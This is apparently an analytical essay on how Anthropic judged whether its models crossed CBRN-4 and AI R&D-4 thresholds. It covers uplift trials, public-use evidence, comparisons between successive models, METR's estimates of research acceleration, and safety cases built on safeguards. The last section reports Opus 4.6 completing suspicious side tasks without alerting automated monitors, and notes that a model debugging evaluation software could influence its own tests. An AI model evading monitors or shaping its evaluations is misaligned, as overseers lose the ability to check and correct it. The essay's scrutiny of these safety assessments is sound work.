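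An error about AI R&D-4 would also have changed little in practice. A model that reached that threshold needed the ASL-3 security standard, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic supplied that case in the sabotage report, specifically so that it would not have to depend on a subjective finding about the threshold. It had no similar fallback for CBRN-4, where an error would have left the model without safeguards that the policy called for.

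### What uplift trials could exclude

For CBRN-4, Anthropic relied partly on a trial in which scientists with PhDs wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme, which counted up to 18 critical failures, meaning errors that would stop a protocol from working. A group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures. An average below 1.8 would have concerned Anthropic, so it counted the result as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

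This is a better kind of evidence than a survey, because it measures what people achieve with the model. If protocols written with its help are full of fatal errors, it is probably not yet giving expert-level guidance. But Anthropic had run the same trial on earlier models and given the participants different amounts of time:

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
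| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

The number of failures falls with each extra day, so time alone could explain the whole ranking. Anthropic acknowledged that the different conditions might explain some of the gap, but also cited the trial as showing that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The pattern also matters for the threshold, because a state weapons programme has teams of specialists and can take months. A result from individuals with three days can't rule out much about what such a programme could do with the model.

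Anthropic had also changed the mark. In earlier rounds it had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important signal, and Opus 4.5 came within about one failure of that. After consulting experts, it lowered the mark to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the difficulty of turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. Opus 4.6 met neither mark, so the change did not affect the finding, but it made the margin look much wider.

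In the other trial, 20 molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours on reports about novel biological work. Those with a Claude model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but with so few people, this is weak evidence that the two were equally helpful. More than a dozen experts who questioned the model found it good at summarising literature and producing ideas quickly, but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones.

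Together, this evidence made it more likely than not that Opus 4.6 was below CBRN-4. Anthropic wrote that the finding was less clear than it would like, partly because restrictions on secret information limited what the company knew about how states would use a model.

### What public use could exclude

METR reasonably cited months of public use as evidence, because millions of attempts by outsiders can reveal abilities that a few testers missed. How much the lack of reports shows depends on whether anyone would have noticed and reported the capability.

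Suppose a model has an 18% chance of being above a threshold, as in the earlier example, and that if it were above, there would be an 80% chance of somebody publicly reporting a clear sign of this within three months. Three months without a report would then lower the probability that the model is above the threshold to about 4%. If the users who benefited had strong reasons to keep quiet, as a weapons programme would, the chance of a report might be only 10%, and three months without one would leave the probability above 16%.

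Automated research falls between these cases. Many people would boast about automating research, but an AI company that had automated its own might treat that as a trade secret.

The larger problem is that a record of public use does not exist when a developer needs it. Anthropic had to make its finding before releasing Opus 4.6, and METR could add that record only because it was writing almost three months later. A developer that released a model to learn whether it was safe would take the risk that the finding was supposed to prevent. For some models, this evidence never becomes available. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes how Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair important software before attackers had access to anything similar. As a result, far fewer people had a chance to discover what else the model could do.

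### Comparing each model with the last

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic increasingly assessed new models by comparing them with earlier ones. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.7 not substantially different from Opus 4.6 on the main risks. Opus 4.7 was also well behind Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could rule out any threshold for Opus 4.7 that it had already ruled out for Mythos Preview.

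Comparing a new model with a stronger one is a more reliable way to rule out a threshold than comparing it with a weaker one. If Mythos Preview was below a threshold, a less capable model is below it too, whatever the size of the gap. But when the new model is more capable than the old one, somebody has to judge that the improvement was too small to reach the threshold.

Either way, the comparison only applies an earlier finding to a later model. The Opus 4.7 system card included a longer staff survey about Mythos Preview. Most respondents did not expect it to become a full replacement for an entry-level researcher, but they were almost evenly divided on whether it would manage ambiguous week-long tasks, which staff had named as one of the main weaknesses of Opus 4.6. If those judgements were wrong, the findings for later models that depended on them would be wrong too.

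Small doubts also accumulate. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that one model is below a threshold, and each later comparison has a 5% chance of missing a crossing. After four more models, its confidence should fall to about 77%, even though every comparison looked reassuring.

Two models can have almost the same overall capability score and pose different dangers, so each threshold needs its own comparison. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic treated Opus 5 as having passed the thresholds that earlier models were treated as passing, and as below those that Mythos had not passed, because its capabilities were roughly similar. On Anthropic's general capability index, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scored 161. But Opus 5 was worse than Mythos 5 at combining software flaws into an attack, partly because Anthropic had avoided training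 it on cyber tasks, and it looked marginally better at virology.

Mowshowitz accepted the findings but complained that the tests of autonomous research remained fully saturated, and he saw no sign that Anthropic was replacing them.

### Measuring the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold is two years' progress in one year, which does not depend on whether a model passes a particular set of tasks. A developer can try to measure the pace of research directly by plotting the scores of successive models against time.

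In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

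Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to rule the threshold out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold, which METR calls an early warning. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

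METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from those figures gives about a 40% chance that the true rate was above two. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3, which is wider. A measurement this uncertain can't establish whether the threshold has been crossed.

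Even a precise number would leave two questions about what the threshold means. The first is which period to use as the baseline. Anthropic defined the threshold against the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared the past year with the period just before October 2025. If progress was already faster in that period than it had been up to 2024, then 1.9 times the later rate could be more than twice the earlier one. The second is whether to count the whole speed-up or only the part that AI caused. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If progress had exactly doubled, AI's share would bring the rate to only 1.8 times the old one, and a strict reader could say that the threshold had not been reached.

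Other internal measures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. Staff using Anthropic's best unreleased model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the models were improving about twice as fast. That gap supports METR's doubts about surveys, though it may also mean that other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, slow research down. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from none in February, under human supervision. This figure describes how Anthropic divides its work, which could change without making the company faster.

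Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing evidence about a danger could bring that danger about, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

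A developer that relies on the measured pace of progress also learns of an acceleration only after it has happened, because detecting one requires the scores of several models. The estimates in Anthropic's documents kept rising through the autumn. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives them as at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one for a Haiku model. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

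Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, by a different argument. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November stock market filing in which the company said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

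As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company. The old practice of clearing models one by one therefore works poorly for this threshold. Many models contribute to the pace of research, including some that nobody outside the company has used, so a developer could truthfully clear each one even if the overall pace exceeded the limit.

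By including a forecast, Anthropic also stopped waiting for a conclusive measurement, which was sensible for a threshold meant as a warning. But if the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought they might have, the determination came almost four months late.

### Relying on safeguards instead

A developer that can't make a convincing case that its model lacks a capability can instead assume the model has it and argue that safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This is the second of the two kinds of safety case that Shah and colleagues describe, and its great advantage is that a saturated test doesn't weaken it.

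The developer then needs different evidence, which has to cover each way the capability could lead to harm and show that something blocks it. People might misuse the model through the company's products, thieves might steal its weights, or the model might cause harm on its own initiative inside the company. A filter on users' requests doesn't protect against the last two.

For misuse, the developer has to show that its safeguards work against people trying to defeat them. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and an attacker needs ten dangerous answers. If blocked requests have no consequences, the attacker will have all ten answers after about 200 requests. If the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, almost no attacker will get ten answers without opening many accounts. So in addition to the catch rate, the developer needs evidence about how quickly it notices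 repeated attempts, what it does about them, and how long it takes to fix a weakness once somebody finds one.

Claude Fable 5 was a release of this kind. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's filters cover biology, cyberattacks and the development of frontier models, and that about 5% of ordinary requests trigger them. A wide range of biology questions go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also requires users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Mowshowitz finds the filters imprecise but argues that without them the public would have had no access to a model of this class.

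Tests of safeguards have the same weakness as tests of a model's abilities. Even 300 failed attempts to get past a filter are only weak evidence that an attacker with a better method would also fail. However, the developer can repair a filter after a successful attack, whereas it can't easily remove a capability from a model.

The evidence is harder to get when the concern is that a model might act against its developer's wishes. The developer has to show either that the model has no goals that would lead it to do so or that monitoring would catch it in time. Both become harder to show as models improve. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Anthropic had also used the model, under time pressure, to debug the software that ran its evaluations. Anthropic did not think this created a significant risk, but acknowledged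 that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it.

A developer still has to assess capability, because it needs to know roughly what it is guarding against. Opus 5's filters trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's, which would mean they trigger on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. Mowshowitz asked why Fable 5 needed stricter biology filters if Opus 5, which looked slightly better at virology, did not. Anthropic answered by pointing to Opus 5's weaker capabilities, saying that it wasted effort checking its own work and tended to overcomplicate tasks. Sending blocked questions to Opus 4.8 likewise makes sense only if Opus 4.8 can't give the dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own.
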